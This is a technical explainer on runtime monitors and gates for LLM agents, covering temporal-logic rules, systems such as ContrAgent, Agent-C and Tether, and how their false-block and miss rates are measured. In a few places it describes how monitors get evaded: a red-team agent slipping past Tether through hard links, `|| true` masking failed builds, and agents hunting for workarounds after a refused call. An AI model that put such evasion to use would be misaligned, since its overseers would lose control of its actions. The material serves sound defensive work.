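Naumovich and Clarke (2000), in *Classifying Properties*, warn that deciding whether a property is safety, liveness or neither can take significant mathematical insight. If the property is written as a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite sequences, a program can apply the test that Alpern and Schneider (1987) describe in *Recognizing safety and liveness*. Such a machine can reject a trace because it has no permitted move or because it stops visiting certain "accepting" states. The test removes states that cannot lead to an accepting one, then marks all the remaining states as accepting, so that only a missing move can cause a rejection. If the machine still accepts exactly the same traces, the property is a safety property.

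Looking for the call that would complete a violation usually helps to show whether a sentence in an instruction file states a safety property. "Never forget to run the tests" has no such call, because the agent could always run them next. Although the sentence begins with "never", it states a liveness property, F test. This is the negation of G ¬test, "never run the tests", which is a safety property. The negation of a safety property is often not a safety property, so double negatives such as "never forget" are worth checking.

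"Never take more than ten steps to restore the build" also requires something to happen, but its deadline makes it a safety property. If the agent sees a compiler error and its next ten calls include no clean build, the tenth call completes a bad prefix. But a gate can't enforce every safety property. It can refuse calls, but that doesn't repair the build. Even if the gate allows only a build check as the tenth call, the check may still find errors.

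"Never leave the build broken" has two natural readings. It could mean that the code must compile after every call, which is a safety property but forbids much ordinary work. To rename a function, for example, an agent may edit the definition first and then the files that use it, and the code doesn't compile in between. More likely, the developer means that the code must compile when the agent stops. Compliance with that requirement can't be determined until then, because a later edit can break or repair the build.

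"Never delete without approval" is a safety property because the violation is complete as soon as the agent deletes something without approval. It can be written as ¬delete W approve, where W means "weak until". Replacing W with U ("until") would also require approval to happen eventually. Xiao and colleagues give an example contract for a customer-service agent that requires an approval and forbids refunds before it. A session fails this contract if nobody asks for a refund or approves one. A developer who wants only a prohibition should use W.

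The formula with W has another weakness, which is that a single approval permits every later deletion. If each deletion needs its own approval, the rule becomes

G(delete → Y(¬delete S approve))

where Y means "at the previous position". The agent must have received an approval and not deleted anything since. Even this version would let an agent get approval to delete one file and then delete another. Propositional LTL has no variables for file names, so a predicate has to make the comparison. ContrAgent has a predicate that checks whether a field of the call equals a stored value. A harness could store the approved path and compare it with the path in the deletion command.

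### When the session ends

The definition of liveness assumes that the trace can continue, which is no longer true once a session ends. If the agent never ran the tests, it has definitely violated F test, even though no finite beginning of the trace was a bad prefix.

The finite end can also change the class of a formula. Take a shorter deadline, "after an edit, the next call must run the formatter":

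G(edit → X format)

The rule that a formatter call must immediately follow every edit is a safety property on infinite traces, because any other call right after an edit completes a bad prefix. In LTLf, an otherwise compliant trace that ends with an edit violates the formula, because X ("next") is false at the last position. Appending a formatter call would make the trace satisfy the formula, so the violating trace has no bad prefix and the formula is not a safety property on finite traces. Brunello and colleagues also define a weak "next" that is true at the last position, and with it the formula is a safety property on finite traces too.

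Another solution is to treat the end of the session as an action. A harness could record the model's final message as an event called `end` and check it like any other action. "Never forget to run the tests" then becomes

G(end → O test)

where O means "now or at some earlier position". This is a safety property, and the message is the action that would complete the violation. A gate can hold it back and tell the model to run the tests first. The change of meaning is small but important. If the user closes the program or the session crashes, no final message appears, and the trace satisfies the formula even though the agent never ran the tests.

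Without an `end` event, a monitor has to distinguish violations that are final from those that the agent can still put right. Xiao and colleagues use four verdicts for this:

- Permanently satisfied: the trace and every possible continuation satisfy the formula.
- Currently satisfied: the trace satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- Currently violated: the trace violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
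- Permanently violated: the trace and every possible continuation violate the formula.

*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) defines the same verdicts but calls the two current ones "temporary", because they can change as the trace grows.

The following session, which has no gate, produces all four. Here `clean` is short for ¬edit S build_ok, the condition from R2 that the agent has seen an error-free build and has not edited anything since. On a finite trace, F G clean is true exactly when `clean` is true at the last position, so the formula expresses "Never leave the build broken". A real rule would also need an exception for sessions without edits.

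| The agent's call | R1: G ¬compile | Tests not forgotten: F test | Build not left broken: F G clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edits `auth.ts` | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently violated |
| 2. Reads the compiler's output, which shows no errors | currently satisfied | currently violated | currently satisfied |
| 3. Runs `npm test` | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently satisfied |
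| 4. Edits `user.ts` | currently satisfied | permanently satisfied | currently violated |
| 5. Runs `npm run compile`, which reports errors | permanently violated | permanently satisfied | currently violated |

If the session ends after the fifth call, the current verdicts become final, and the agent has left the build broken. ContrAgent blocks a call only when it would make a violation permanent. At the end of a session, ContrAgent reminds the agent of outstanding obligations and records a failure if the agent still doesn't meet them.

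A safety property on finite traces never receives the verdict "currently violated", because any trace that violates it already contains a bad prefix, which makes the violation permanent. Xiao and colleagues use this to show that checking a complete recording against a safety property finds a violation exactly when some prefix of the recording had already permanently violated it. This does not hold for liveness properties, which the monitor must also check at the end of the session.

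## Turning a temporal formula into a monitor that blocks

A formula defines which traces break a rule, but a harness must allow or refuse each proposed call before running it. A monitor reads a trace step by step and reports violations, and a gate is a monitor that can also refuse a call. A gate for R2, the ban on running tests when there are compilation errors, needs only a few lines of code.

### R2 as a machine with two states

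The formula for R2 with the past operator S ("since") is

G(test → (¬edit S build_ok))

To apply it, the gate has to know whether the condition in the inner brackets, `clean` for short, is true. A program could work this out by rereading the whole session at every call, but it doesn't have to. Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, uses the standard shortcut: p S q is true now if q is true now, or if p is true now and p S q was true one position earlier. For `clean`, the shortcut becomes

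clean now = build_ok ∨ (¬edit ∧ clean before)

The gate therefore has to store a single bit, so it has two states, clean and dirty. It starts dirty because the agent has not yet seen a build. An error-free build moves it to clean, an edit moves it to dirty, and any other call leaves the state unchanged. The gate allows a test run only in the clean state.

| Proposed call | State before | Decision | State after |
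|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Edit `auth.ts` | dirty | allow | dirty |
| 2. Read the compiler's output, which shows no errors | dirty | allow | clean |
| 3. Run `npm test` | clean | allow | clean |
| 4. Edit `user.ts` | clean | allow | dirty |
| 5. Run `npm test` | dirty | block | dirty |

The third and fifth calls contain the same text, so a pattern-matching deny rule would have to allow both or block both. The gate blocks the fifth because the agent has edited `user.ts` since it last saw a clean build. If the agent reads the compiler's output again and finds no errors, the gate returns to its clean state and the tests can run.

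A monitor that only reads recordings needs a third state, violated, which it enters when tests run in the dirty state and never leaves. The gate doesn't need this state because it blocks the call that would lead to it.

The request shows whether a call edits a file or runs the tests, but only the result shows whether a build was clean. The gate therefore decides before each call and updates its state afterwards. This causes a problem when one command both builds and runs the tests, such as `npm run build && npm test`. The formula permits this command if the build turns out clean, because both events share a position, but the gate has to decide before the build has run. A cautious gate treats the build as not clean and blocks the command, even if the formula would have permitted it. The agent can avoid this false block by making two separate calls.

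### Compiling the formula or rewriting it

It is easy to work out the machine for R2 by hand. For formulas in general, software can do it in two ways.

One way to build the monitor is to compile the formula into a deterministic finite automaton before the session starts. The automaton has a finite set of states, and each state has exactly one next state for each combination of predicate values. R2 has three predicates, so every state has eight outgoing transitions. The compiler marks the states in which the trace so far satisfies the formula. It can also identify the states that have no path to a marked state, and a trace that reaches one of those has permanently violated the formula. During the session, the monitor only evaluates the predicates and looks up the next state, so the time per call doesn't grow as the session gets longer.

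*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* also uses such automata to check rules about the verdicts on other rules. A team that monitors R1 without blocking anything could use such a rule to require that the agent never commits after violating R1.

Compiling a formula can produce an enormous automaton. According to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025), the worst-case size is doubly exponential in the length n of an LTLf formula, but only singly exponential for a formula that uses past operators. If n is 5, 2^(2^n) is about 4.3 billion, while 2^n is 32. *DeepDFA* (2026) notes that the automata are often quite small in practice, as R2's is.

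The other method, progression, builds no automaton. *Decentralised LTL Monitoring* (2011) describes it as a way of monitoring by rewriting. After each event, the monitor replaces the formula with whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. It replaces each predicate with true or false, depending on the event, and rewrites the temporal operators as follows:

- G p becomes (p rewritten) ∧ G p.
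- F p becomes (p rewritten) ∨ F p.
- p W q becomes (q rewritten) ∨ ((p rewritten) ∧ p W q).

These operators look forward, so the example needs the forward version of R2. Let N stand for ¬test W build_ok, meaning "no tests until a clean build", and let A stand for G(edit → N), meaning "after every edit, N applies". R2 is then N ∧ A. On the same five events, progression gives these results:

| Event | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
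|---|---|
| (start) | N ∧ A |
| 1. edit | N ∧ A |
| 2. build_ok | A |
| 3. test | A |
| 4. edit | N ∧ A |
| 5. test | false |

The remaining formula serves as the state, with N ∧ A for dirty and A for clean. At the fifth event, N requires either a clean build or no test run, but the event is a test run and not a clean build. The formula therefore becomes false, and no later events can make it true, so a gate refuses the call.

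The table shows the formulas after simplification. The first edit produces N ∧ N ∧ A, and without simplification every further edit would add another N. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) notes that one rewriting step takes time proportional to the formula's size but can double that size, so the formula can grow exponentially over a long trace. If the monitor simplifies well, the same few formulas recur, as they do in the table.

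### Why progression can report a violation late

Simplification also affects when the monitor notices a violation. Suppose a rule requires the agent to commit every edit eventually and never to commit after tagging a release:

G(edit → F commit) ∧ G(tag → G ¬commit)

The agent edits a file and tags the release without committing. The remaining formula now includes both F commit and G ¬commit, which no continuation can satisfy together. The tag made a violation inevitable, so an exact gate would have blocked it until the agent had committed. But a simplifier that applies only basic identities, such as "p and false is false", doesn't detect the contradiction. The monitor then reports nothing until the agent tries to commit or the session ends, when it is too late to block the tag.

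*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) states that progression gives the exact verdict only if the simplifier turns every contradiction into false and every formula that is always true into true. A monitor can do this by testing after each event whether any continuation satisfies the remaining formula, but that test can be slow for complicated formulas. Every violation of a safety property such as R1 or R2 is permanent, so the monitor can skip the test that separates permanent violations from those the agent can still repair. The rule about tags needs that test because it contains an obligation to commit.

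ContrAgent, which Xiao and colleagues built to check agents against LTLf rules, uses progression. This makes some reports late, but the work per call depends on the rules and their predicates, not on the length of the session. With 38 to 65 rule sets loaded, the median check took 0.10 milliseconds on a laptop. In the slowest workload timed, the median was 0.59 milliseconds and 99% of checks took less than 1.4 milliseconds. A model usually takes seconds to produce a call.

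### What the gate does after a verdict

The simplest response to a violation is to refuse the call. ContrAgent does this by default, but a rule can also have the gate substitute a safe alternative or pass the decision to a person. For R1, a sensible substitute for `npm run compile` would be to read the output of the background compile task. The harness should tell the model about the substitution, or the model may treat the output as the result of a fresh compilation. Asking a person suits deliberately broad rules, but an agent working unattended must wait for the answer.

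*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a system that offers a similar choice. The system can ask the user, run a predefined action, or tell the model that it has violated a rule and let it plan a correction. Its fourth option, "stop", ends the whole task, which is much harsher than refusing one call.

Whatever the gate does, its message should identify the rule involved and what would satisfy it. ContrAgent sends the model the rule's identifier, a short explanation and, where possible, the action to take next. For the fifth call in the example, a useful message would be "R2: tests blocked because `user.ts` changed after the last clean build; read the compiler output first". A bare "permission denied" doesn't give the reason, so the model might treat `npm test` as broken and try to run the tests another way.

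The gate must also remove a refused call from the trace it monitors. Suppose the agent requests `npm run compile && npm test` and the gate refuses it under R1. If the call stayed in the trace, R1's formula would be permanently false, and the gate would refuse every later call. The trace would also show a test run that never happened, which would wrongly satisfy a rule such as "never forget to run the tests". ContrAgent therefore evaluates each call and any resulting counter changes provisionally, and rolls both back if a rule forbids the call. The harness can still keep refused calls in a separate log, where a series of them may show that an agent is searching for a workaround.

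### ContrAgent's predicates and contracts

ContrAgent offers a fixed list of predicates that ordinary code can evaluate without a language model. Some test for a discrete fact, such as whether the agent called a certain tool, whether an argument or result matches a pattern, or whether the caller has a permission. Others compare a number, such as the amount of a refund or how many times the agent has used a tool, with a limit. With these predicates, `test` from R2 could be a pattern on the shell tool's argument, and `build_ok` a pattern on the result of reading the compiler's output. ContrAgent keeps running totals outside the formula and passes it only the outcome of each comparison, so counting does not add states.

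The rules are contracts. Each has an assumption, which describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, and a guarantee, which the agent must keep as long as the assumption holds. A contract for R2 could assume that the background compiler is running. If the compiler has crashed and its last output still shows no errors, a report can then attribute the failure to the environment instead of the agent. ContrAgent also checks whether the loaded contracts can all hold at once, and lists the smallest sets that conflict. This helps with long instruction files, where one rule may require what another forbids.

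### The SOPBench experiment

Xiao and colleagues tested the gate on SOPBench, a benchmark in which an agent must follow a written operating procedure in one of seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a hotel and a library. The procedure permits the customer's request in some tasks and forbids it in others. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completes, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks in which the forbidden outcome does not occur. Each setting had 40 tasks, and the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

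| Condition | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 91% | 32% | (1.96 s in total) |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The 32% comes from a condition in which nobody had told the model the rules, so it does not measure disobedience. Putting the rules in the prompt raised safety to 94%, only four points below the gate. The difference in success was larger, because the prompted model also refused many requests that the procedure allowed, and the second model blocked even more of them. The prompted model completed 87% of permitted tasks when procedures had one or two constraints, but only 18% when they had ten or more. The gate's success was at least 77% in every group, and its safety was at least 92%.

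The gate lowered the success rate in the healthcare setting from 90% to 83%. The agent received the message about the blocked call and could have tried again, but did not, so even a good message helps only if the model acts on it.

These results come from one model, but Xiao and colleagues also ran the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Safety with the rules in the prompt dropped from 94% to 45%, while the gate kept safety at 98%. Success with the gate fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking a weak model's wrong actions doesn't make it take the right ones. Newer models may well refuse fewer permitted requests when given the rules in a prompt, which would shrink the gate's main advantage.

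A further test weakens confidence in the 98%. Xiao and colleagues ran the same contracts over recorded SOPBench sessions from 23 models. The contracts wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of safe sessions for 19 of the models, but caught only about 75% of the unsafe ones, and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the gate had caught only 55% of violations in the live experiment, safety would have been about 69%. However, the recorded sessions may contain violations that are harder to catch than those in the live experiment. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that the contracts don't cover, because correcting the most influential predicate raised the detection rate by only 0.3 points.

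In recordings of τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, there was no task that Claude 3.7 completed in all four attempts without breaking a rule. Nearly all of its successful sessions broke the same rule, which forbids writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule left out, Claude 3.7 completed between 19% and 59% of tasks in all four attempts without a violation, depending on the setting. A monitor doesn't measure how much a violation matters, so a team should look at what a rule would have blocked before it lets the monitor block anything.

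All of this concerns customer service, where a refund is a call to a refund tool with the amount in a labelled field. A shell command is much harder to interpret, so predicates for coding agents are less reliable. Two of the three authors also work for Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent's code.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

AgentSpec has no temporal formulas. Each rule has a triggering event, a list of conditions to check and a response. For example, one rule in the paper applies whenever the agent is about to run Python, and it prompts the user if the program requests a page from a site not on a trusted list and also outputs the content. The conditions are Python functions that can read everything the agent has done so far, so a developer could write R2 as an AgentSpec rule. However, the developer would have to program the search for the last edit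 and the last clean build, whereas ContrAgent derives that bookkeeping from the formula.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on 750 requests for risky code, in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the programs did not contain the requested flaw. Excluding those categories raises the rate to 91%. On inspection, 58 of the flagged programs were harmless. In a test of agents that do household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous action, and completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For code, checking the conditions took about 3 milliseconds, in runs that averaged 25 seconds.

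Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe, intervenes earlier, while the model is still writing the call. Its rules can compare arguments between calls without the special predicate that propositional LTL would need. For example, a rule can require that before the agent reads a file, it has opened a file with the same name. Agent-C handles each proposed call as follows:

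1. It adds the call to the trace so far and translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas.
2. It asks Z3, a program that searches for solutions to such formulas, whether any continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules.
3. If Z3 finds one, the call goes ahead. Otherwise, Agent-C discards the call, and the model writes another.

With an open model, Agent-C can back up to the start of the tool's name and continue from there. With a commercial model behind an API, it must resend the whole prompt. Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks with backtracking and 36.5% without it. If Z3 gives no answer within its two-minute limit, Agent-C discards the call, so a timeout can block a permitted call but can't let a forbidden one through.

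Kamath and colleagues compared the systems on τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark. These are the results for its ordinary retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B:

| Guardrail | Sessions that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
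| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

As on SOPBench, a judging model made the agent complete far fewer tasks. Agent-C lets a call through only if it complies with the encoded rules, so its perfect score shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules capture everything in the written policy. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for the comparison, and rules written by someone else might have narrowed the gap. With the same model, AgentSpec completed slightly more of the airline tasks than Agent-C did (38.7% against 35.8%).

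Stronger models had less to gain from Agent-C. Claude Sonnet 4.5 already followed the retail policy in 93% of sessions without a guardrail, and Agent-C raised its completed tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%. Agent-C made a bigger difference when users tried to talk the agent into something forbidden. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude did the harmful thing 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C also slows agents down. Across retail and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B averaged 480 seconds per task with Agent-C, compared with 409 with AgentSpec and 333 with no guardrail.

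### Several agents at once

So far, the trace has been a single ordered list, but when several agents work in parallel, there may be no such list that all of them can see. In Bollig's example, one agent runs the tests on a proposed change, another checks its security, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The test agent reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends a second message, but the committer decides to merge before that message arrives. In a log sorted by sending time, the failure comes before the merge, so a monitor that reads the log would flag the merge as a violation, even though the committer could not have known about the failure.

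Bollig's Causal Past Logic evaluates a rule on what the deciding agent could have learned by the time it decides: its own earlier actions, the messages it has received, and whatever the senders knew when they sent them. The committer's rule is much like R2. As of the latest point in the test agent's history that the committer knows about, the tests must have passed, with no failure or new test cycle since that pass. The result must also be for the version now up for merging, because a pass on an earlier version doesn't show that the changed patch would pass.

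Every message carries the number of events the sender knows of from each agent, along with the current truth values of the rule's parts. The receiver keeps whichever information is newer. Bollig gave a computer-checked proof that the values calculated this way match the definition of the logic. For the merge rule, which involves four participants, the bookkeeping took less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message.

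The committer in the example still merges a change that has failed a test. If a team can't accept that, the committer has to ask for the latest result and wait for the answer. This is easier to solve when coding agents share one harness, because a single gate can handle their calls one at a time and use that order. Overlapping calls remain a problem, for instance when one agent edits a file while another's tests are running.

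### Proofs about the monitor itself

A gate is also software and can have bugs. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind system for agents that use a terminal. Its monitor is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs about programs. Tether stores a sensitivity label for every file, which is more than R2's single bit. The system lets an agent upload a harmless report, but blocks the same command once the agent has copied a confidential inventory over the report.

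The proofs establish four things about how the monitor decides:

- If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules cannot reverse the denial.
- No other part of a policy can bypass a policy that it marks as required.
- The order in which the author lists the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the monitor's state unchanged, which is the rollback that ContrAgent also performs.

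Sistla and colleagues also proved seven guarantees for the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that the monitor denies every attempt to gain administrator rights once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data. The guarantees hold for traces of any length, so they cover untested sessions.

In recorded sessions from two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless sessions. The comparison somewhat favours Tether because its developers refined the policy on benchmark sessions. They also left out sessions with actions that Tether can't follow in detail, such as database queries, and harmful edits to files the agent was allowed to change.

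The proofs start from a list of actions such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". To get this list, Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system and infers what the command did. It keeps the changes only if the policy allows all the actions. Sistla and colleagues did not prove this inference correct but tested it with random workflows and with an agent that tried to get past the monitor. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version. Although the monitor's logic had been proved, it received an incomplete list of actions because the inference overlooked, among other things, hard links (second names for the same file). After two rounds of fixes, the agent no longer succeeded.

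## Deciding whether the forbidden event has happened

Like Tether, any gate can give a wrong verdict if it has wrong information about what the agent did. The formula for R2, for example, works only if something sets `edit`, `test` and `build_ok` correctly at every call.

### Exact and judged predicates

An ordinary program can compute an exact predicate, like those in ContrAgent, from what the harness records, such as a file path or a command's exit code. A judged predicate depends on meaning, so a person or a model has to interpret the action. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives examples of both for an assistant that handles email and payments. Checking a daily limit on transfers to one recipient requires only a running total, but checking a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a judgment about what the email contains.

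The five example prohibitions divide as follows:

| Rule | What an exact test can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (`npm run compile`) | the command's text, or the programs that start | nothing |
| R2 (tests and compilation errors) | edits and test runs from the tool calls, clean builds from the compiler's output | nothing |
| R3 (UI and database layers) | the imports in each file | nothing, once the team has decided whether indirect imports count |
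| R4 (credentials) | whether a known password or key appears | whether an unfamiliar string is a credential |
| R5 (storage keys) | whether the key's name starts with another component's name | whether the code uses the key only to change that component |

An exact predicate can still test the wrong thing. For example, a developer might define `build_ok` as "the build command returned exit code 0", which conventionally means success, but `npm run build || true` returns 0 even when the build fails. Once someone notices the mistake, a better test fixes it permanently. A judge's errors are harder to remove because they don't follow a rule that anyone can correct.

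R4 is two rules. The exact version forbids particular strings, such as the password of the production database. GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs such as tests, enforces this version for its logs by redacting stored secrets that a job prints. According to GitHub's *Secrets*, this works only for secrets that the job uses, and developers have to register other sensitive values themselves. GitHub does not guarantee the redaction, because a program can transform a value before printing it. In Base64 encoding, for example, the password `hunter2` becomes `aHVudGVyMg==`. GitHub's *Secrets reference* also advises against storing structured data as a secret, because if a job prints only one field of a record, the output doesn't match the whole record.

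The judged version of R4 forbids any credential, including those nobody has registered. Patterns can find some of them because many services issue keys in a fixed format, but they also match made-up keys in test files and miss ordinary passwords. GitHub therefore also uses a model, which, according to its *What is an Application Card?*, finds unstructured secrets that pattern matching cannot.

Scanners still miss many credentials. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, tested nine scanners on 194 credentials from the JavaScript that one organisation's web applications sent to browsers. The best scanner that only reads code found 36.6% of them, and the best one that also considers what happens when the code runs found 77.8%. All nine missed the same 27 credentials (13.9%). The rates may differ elsewhere, since most of this organisation's applications used Microsoft's Azure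 services.

### Labelling single events

Even if a rule contains a judged predicate, a language model doesn't have to judge the whole rule. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, present TRAC, a system in which a language model labels single events and a program reasons about their order. They call the first part a labelling function:

L : (I × O)⁺ → 2^P

I is the set of possible inputs to the agent, O is the set of its possible outputs, and P is the set of predicates. The labelling function takes the sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns the predicates that are true now. For example, after the agent reads a clean compiler output, the function for R2 should return {build_ok}. A labelling function can be a pattern, a unit test, a person or a language model.

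At each step, TRAC does the following:

1. It records the agent's latest input and output.
2. The labelling function decides which predicates are true.
3. TRAC updates the formula by progression, as ContrAgent does.
4. If the formula has become false, TRAC reports a violation and lists the steps that led to it.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that if the labels are perfect, every violation TRAC reports is real. A wrong label removes this guarantee and can affect later steps. For example, if the labeller mistakes a failed build for a clean one, R2's gate moves to its clean state and allows every test run until the next edit.

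Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with language models that judge whole logs. Their test agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal in a text game and used a thermometer in a simulated laboratory, under rules such as "package2 should be delivered before package1 is delivered". Over 40 runs, TRAC identified violations more accurately than the judges. Even with the small model Qwen 2.5 7B as its labeller, TRAC matched or beat much larger judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges worked examples and the correct labels for every step did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising them.

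The scoring somewhat favours TRAC, because the correct answers came from running TRAC itself with perfect labels. In this experiment, TRAC restarted each rule after a violation. If a package may be loaded only once, TRAC flags the second loading but treats the third as if it were the first. A judge that flagged the third loading would be marked wrong, even though its reading of the rule is reasonable.

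The labellers' own accuracy varied more between tasks than between models:

| Labelling model | Trucks | Cooking | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

A larger model made almost no difference in the truck task, so the difficulty there probably comes from the predicates or the information the labeller received. If errors are independent, even a labeller with 98% accuracy has only about a 36% chance of getting every label right in a 50-step session.

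A second experiment tested reasoning about order alone. Alamdari and colleagues generated lists of unrelated observations, such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether a list satisfied a temporal rule. Half of the lists did, so guessing would score 50%. The simple rule required one event and then, at some later step, another. The complex rule allowed 16 different sequences of events. The experiment varied three things:

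- **Distance between events.** With the simple rule, smaller models became less accurate once the two events were about 10 steps apart, and fell almost to chance as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. The strongest models remained accurate with this rule but also declined with the complex one.
- **Number of rules.** Accuracy fell as the number of rules to check rose from 1 to 20. With simple rules, this mainly affected the smaller models, but with complex rules it affected the strongest ones too.
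- **Number of propositions.** Adding irrelevant facts to each step had the same effect, with the strongest models declining only on the complex rule.

Adding more precise wording or the LTL formula to the prompt did not reliably help. The models date from about the time of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, and newer ones can probably handle longer gaps. R2's gate needs only one stored bit, no matter if the last edit was 10 or 1,000 calls ago, so a developer has little reason to ask a model to track that edit.

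If every predicate is exact, producing the labels doesn't require a model either. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a rule language based on temporal logic that scores an agent's trace without a judge and always gives the same trace the same score.

### False blocks and misses

A gate's false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it blocks, and its miss rate is the share of forbidden actions that it allows. Many judges give each action a score, and the gate blocks actions whose scores reach a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses. Plotting the two rates for every threshold gives a trade-off curve, called an ROC curve.

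Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026, shows this trade-off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a language model reviews shell commands and other risky calls in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. It blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic's employees and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second stage reasons about each flagged call. Together, the stages blocked only 0.4% of ordinary calls but missed 17% of dangerous ones. The 17% comes from just 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

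These rates don't show how often a block is justified, which also depends on how rare violations are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are violations, and a judge has a 1% false-block rate and a 5% miss rate. It blocks about 100 of the 9,990 permitted actions and catches 9.5 of the 10 violations on average. Fewer than 9% of its blocks are right. Auto mode's measured rates would give these results for the same 10,000 actions:

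| Judge | False blocks | Violations caught | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false blocks, 5% misses | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 849 | 9.3 | 1.1% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 17% |

For half of its blocks to be right, the judge in the first row would need a false-block rate of about 0.1%.

A detector can score well on a test with equal numbers of secrets and harmless strings, yet give mostly false warnings in a codebase where secrets are rare. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.985 for a fine-tuned model on 1,500 secrets and 1,500 harmless strings. F1 combines the share of flagged strings that are secrets with the share of secrets that the model flags. If both shares were 98.5%, the model would wrongly flag 1.5% of the harmless strings. At the same error rates, about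 60% of its warnings would be false in a codebase where one candidate string in 100 is a secret.

How much a false block matters depends on who has to deal with it. In auto mode, the agent usually does, and Anthropic says this takes a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness hands over to the user. False alarms do more harm when a developer has to read each one. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* warns that they delay fixes for real leaks and make people trust the alerts less.

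People are also poor judges of routine actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. The experiment also measured only how often dangerous commands were missed, not how often safe ones were blocked, so it can't show whether auto mode has a better trade-off between the two.

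A judge's misses add up over many actions, just as a model's own violations do. If each of H actions is independently a violation with probability q, and the judge independently misses a share β of violations, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − qβ)^H

With H = 10,000, q = 0.001 and β = 0.05, this is about 39%.

Exact tests can improve these numbers by reducing the number of actions the judge reviews. Claude Code already lets file reads and edits inside the project skip the reviewing model. Suppose exact tests clear 9,000 of the 10,000 actions without letting any of the 10 violations through. The same judge would then wrongly block about 10 actions and catch about 9.5 violations, so almost half of its blocks would be right. In practice, the gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining actions are harder to judge.

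### The best possible judge

A better judge can improve both rates, but only until it has made full use of its information. Suppose a judge's only output is a score of low, medium or high:

| Score | Share of violations | Share of permitted actions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 14 |
| Medium | 25% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 80% | 0.06 |

Blocking only high scores misses 30% of violations and blocks 5% of permitted actions. Blocking medium scores as well reduces misses to 5% but raises false blocks to 20%. If the gate instead blocks a random half of the medium scores along with all the high ones, it misses 17.5% of violations and blocks 12.5% of permitted actions. No other rule based on the same three scores misses fewer violations at the same rate of false blocks, because the gate first blocks the scores that are most common among violations relative to permitted actions.

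Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to gates. For any maximum miss rate, there is a lowest achievable false-block rate, and together these points form a frontier. No rule that uses the same information can beat this frontier, even if it combines several judges that read the same text. Both stages of auto mode receive the same record of the session, so the same frontier limits them.

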